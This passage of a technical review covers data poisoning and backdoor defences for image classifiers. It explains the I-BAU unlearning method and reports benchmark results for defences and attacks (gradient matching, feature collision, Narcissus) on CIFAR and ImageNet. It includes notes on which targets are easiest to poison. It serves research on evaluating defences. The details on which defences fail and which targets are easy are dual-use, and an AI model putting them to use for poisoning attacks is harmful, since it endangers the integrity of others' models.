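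The inner problem is to find the one perturbation $\delta$ that, when added to every image, most increases the loss on the correct labels. The outer problem is to change the model so that it gives the correct labels despite $\delta$. The inner problem uses the loss on the correct labels because the defender doesn't know which label the attacker wants. This also means the method doesn't need to assume that only a few classes are targets.

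This is a min-max problem, so the defender should be able to hold the perturbation fixed when updating the model. Zeng and colleagues tried this simple alternation 20 times, using an existing method to find the perturbations. The attack success rate fell slowly and erratically, and it varied a lot between runs. Part of their explanation is that the shortcut is valid only at an exact maximum, which the inner search doesn't reach. (They also say that the underlying theorem requires a convex loss, but a unique maximum is enough.)

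I-BAU therefore includes the response term:

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial\theta} + \left(\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial H}{\partial\delta}, \qquad \frac{d\delta}{d\theta} = -\big(\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H\big)^{-1}\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}H$$

Each round has three steps:

1. Start from a perturbation of zero and increase the loss for a few steps.
2. Estimate the response of the perturbation to the model with an iterative solver.
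3. Update the model with the full hypergradient.

This is the implicit formula from the early attacks on simple classifiers, with the roles reversed. The Hessian is also far smaller here because it has one row per pixel value (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image) instead of one per weight.

The derivation of the formula assumes an exact maximum, where the response term of a min-max problem is zero. The term therefore helps only as a correction, when the perturbation is close to the maximum but not at it. For example, let $H = \theta\delta - \tfrac12\delta^2$. The best perturbation is $\delta = \theta$, so at $\theta = 1$ the true slope of the maximum is 1. If the inner search stops at $\delta = 0.8$, treating the perturbation as fixed gives a slope of 0.8. The response term adds $1\times 0.2$, which brings the total to exactly 1.

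The correction fails if the size limit stops the perturbation from growing. With a limit of 0.5 in the same example, the true slope is 0.5, but the formula gives 1. Zeng and colleagues use a large limit, which may make this rare. Their convergence theorem also assumes that the inner loss is strongly convex in the perturbation, which is not true for a deep network.

Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the training data poisoned and 5,000 clean images for the repair. Across eight attacks, it cut success rates from 85–100% to 3–18%. Clean accuracy fell by about one to three percentage points in seven attacks and by six in the other. By Zeng and colleagues' criteria, each of the six rival defences failed in at least three cases. In the attack that shifted every class to the next, Neural Cleanse left a success rate of 83% and I-BAU left 10%.

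Two of the eight triggers were faint patterns from the 2019 attack that first treated the search for a trigger as a bilevel problem. I-BAU and Neural Cleanse each reduced the attack success rate for both from 100% to below 10%, so optimising a trigger doesn't automatically make it harder to remove.

I-BAU was also fast, taking about 7 seconds to bring an attack's success rate below 20%, compared with 45 seconds for the next fastest method. With only 100 clean images, it reduced one attack's success rate from 100% to 4%, although clean accuracy fell from 85% to 77%. The CIFAR-10 comparison favoured I-BAU somewhat, because the researchers stopped it when its clean accuracy matched that of the best rival, a reference point that a real defender would not have.

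### I-BAU in later tests

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran about 3,000 experiments on some of the methods. On CIFAR-100, I-BAU left an average attack success rate of about 25% and a clean accuracy of about 39%. Another defence kept clean accuracy above 80% but left most of the backdoors working. I-BAU reduced clean accuracy nearly as much when there was no poison, and on ImageNet clean accuracy collapsed almost completely.

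I-BAU was one of the most consistent defences in the same study, measured by how little the attack success rate varied between datasets. This measure is misleading because a model that gets almost everything wrong also rarely gives the attacker's label.

Abad and colleagues used each method's default settings, which they say probably made several defences look worse than they are. Zeng and colleagues had designed I-BAU's settings for smaller problems, so it might still work on larger datasets if tuned for them. But a defender who doesn't know the attack would struggle to do that tuning.

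Two papers from June 2026 report weaknesses in I-BAU. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that I-BAU did badly against most of the attacks tested. Its proposed rival method reduced average attack success on CIFAR-10 from 97% to 4% and clean accuracy from 90% to 84%. *InstantForget* (2026) reports a planned comparison of twelve defences from a standard software collection, but only four, including I-BAU, completed every run. I-BAU's results varied widely between triggers. Most of the other eight defences produced incomplete or unreadable logs. One of the eight reduced clean accuracy to about 10% in the runs it finished and left the BadNets backdoor fully working.

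Newer removal methods may have the same weakness. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) found that two of them, FT-SAM and SAU, did well on a ResNet-18 but fell behind the paper's own method on the larger ResNet-50. The broader study by Abad and colleagues is better evidence, because each of these papers proposes a method that competes with the ones it tests.

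### Filtering data and changing the training

A defender who has the training data can try to remove the poisoned examples. Spectral Signatures, from 2018, examines the network's internal features for the training images, finds the direction in which they vary most, and discards a preset number of images that lie furthest along it. Other defences change the training itself. Differentially private training, for example, limits each example's gradient and adds noise so that a few examples can't steer the model.

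The table gives results from Abad and colleagues for CIFAR-100, averaged over attacks and network architectures, with 1% of the data poisoned.

| Defence | What it does | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy, no poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | Discards outlying images | 64% | 58% | 69% |
| Metasift | Selects training data that look clean | 23% | 12% | 13% |
| Trap and Replace | Confines the backdoor to a replaceable part of the network | 18% | 55% | 55% |
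| PDB | Plants a backdoor of the defender's own | 37% | 65% | 72% |
| NAD | Retrains the model under the guidance of a second copy | 33% | 65% | 68% |
| I-BAU | Trains against the worst perturbation | 25% | 40% | 40% |

None of these defences stopped the attacks while keeping the model accurate on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and their ranking changed completely between the two datasets. Metasift ruined the model on CIFAR-100 but was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet, where attack success was at most 1% and clean accuracy was 66% to 80%.

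Filtering usually became less effective as more of the data was poisoned. With Spectral Signatures, the average attack success rate rose from 41% when 0.5% of the data was poisoned to 95% when 20% was. Part of this rise is because attacks themselves get stronger with more poison.

The optimised Narcissus trigger was among the hardest to stop. On CIFAR-100, the defences that reduced its success the most also reduced clean accuracy to below 10%. Trap and Replace offered the best compromise, with 22% attack success and 53% clean accuracy. Detection methods based on trigger inversion found BadNets backdoors in several architectures but missed Narcissus backdoors that had been successfully implanted.

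Tests on *Sleeper Agent* found a similar trade-off. On CIFAR-10, Spectral Signatures reduced the attack's success rate from 85% to 37% and kept clean accuracy at 90%. Private training reduced the success rate to 13%, but clean accuracy fell to 70%. Blending training images together, a common way to make training more robust, left attack success at 70%. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, private training mostly left clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 close to the 10% expected from guessing. Results for private training depend heavily on the amount of noise added, so a single result is weak evidence about the method in general.

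### Attacks under common conditions

Published attack results are no more dependable than published defence results. In their benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced four attacks in roughly their original settings, then ran them under shared rules. For the shared tests, they limited the change to each pixel to 8 out of 255, chose classes and images at random, and trained the victim models with ordinary methods, including random crops and flips.

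The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10. "Transfer" means the victim trains only a new last layer on top of a frozen network, which the attacker may or may not know. The first three attacks target single images, and the last two plant backdoors.

| Attack | Original setting | Transfer, known network | Transfer, unknown network | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
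| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Gradient matching | – | – | – | 26% |
| Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1% |
| Saha and colleagues' hidden trigger attack | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

(Convex polytope surrounds the target image with poisoned ones in the network's feature space. The researchers didn't reproduce gradient matching in its original setting.)

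Gradient matching was by far the most successful attack on networks trained from scratch, but its 26% success rate in the benchmark was still much lower than the 90% that Geiping and colleagues had measured. The benchmark allowed pixel changes only half as large, and two of its three victim architectures differed from the attacker's surrogate.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also changed one condition at a time. When victims used a more common optimiser and random crops and flips, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 51%, and that of convex polytope fell from 88% to 19%. The success rate of Saha and colleagues' attack fell from 69% to 18% when the victim was a ResNet-18 instead of a variant of AlexNet, an older network. Flipping the target photograph left to right reduced feature collision's success rate to 7%, a serious problem for an attacker who wants to hide a real object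 from a camera. The success of backdoor attacks depended strongly on patch size.

The share of poisoned data was a poor measure of the attacker's budget. With the share fixed at 1%, success rates changed with no consistent pattern as the size of the training set varied, and for two of the attacks, which one succeeded more often depended on that size. Comparing attacks on datasets of different sizes can therefore rank them wrongly even if the percentages match.

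Some original experiments were also small. One paper used 30 trials per experiment, another used 50, and Saha and colleagues used ten pairs of classes on CIFAR-10. If an attack's true success rate is 70%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 14 percentage points with ten independent trials and about 5 with 100, the number used in most of the benchmark's tests.

### Easy and hard targets

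Average success rates can also hide large differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used gradient matching to attack 100 aeroplane photographs from CIFAR-10, trying each of the nine false labels. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks succeeded in every trial and 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials.

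They tried to predict how hard an image would be to attack without running an attack. Their main measure is how often a network classifies the image correctly during clean training, averaged over all epochs and many random starts. For aeroplanes, attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 images with the highest scores and 94% of the time on the 50 with the lowest. Success also varied with the false label, and for ships it was 67% with one label and 93% with another.

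The measure separates extremes much better than it ranks ordinary images. Among 200 randomly chosen aeroplanes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only $-0.14$. It failed altogether on TinyImageNet, where in one test the images it rated easiest to attack were the hardest. Xu and colleagues suggest that the networks had too few examples per class to train properly.

Some easy targets may hardly need an attack. One photograph of a car had a score of 0.03, meaning that clean networks almost never classified it correctly. In about 13% of the combinations of image and false label that Xu and colleagues studied, a clean model already gave the attacker's label. They removed these cases when comparing labels, but the 94% figure may include some.

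Xu and colleagues recommend reporting an attack's success on the hardest targets instead of the average. That is the right figure for an attacker who must change the label of one particular image. An attacker who can choose among targets will pick an easy one, so even the average understates the danger. Xu and colleagues leave out backdoor attacks because their difficulty depends largely on the trigger, but the choice of classes also matters, as it did for *Sleeper Agent*.

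### Gaps in the usual evaluations

The literature review by Abad and colleagues shows that most tests of defences are narrow. About 73% of the papers used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used ImageNet. The five most popular attacks and the five defences most often used for comparison all dated from 2021 or earlier. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows about the defence. Fewer than half reported clean accuracy, so readers can't tell how many of the other defences stopped the attack but severely reduced the model's accuracy on clean inputs.

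Abad and colleagues ran each defence ten times against the same BadNets attack on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely between runs for more than half. A defence tested only once could easily appear to succeed or fail by chance.

A repair can damage individual classes even when average clean accuracy stays high. With a hundred equally common classes, lowering accuracy on one by 50 percentage points lowers the average by only half a point. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) argues that researchers should check each class separately, and cites earlier work in which removing a backdoor disproportionately harmed the attacker's target class.
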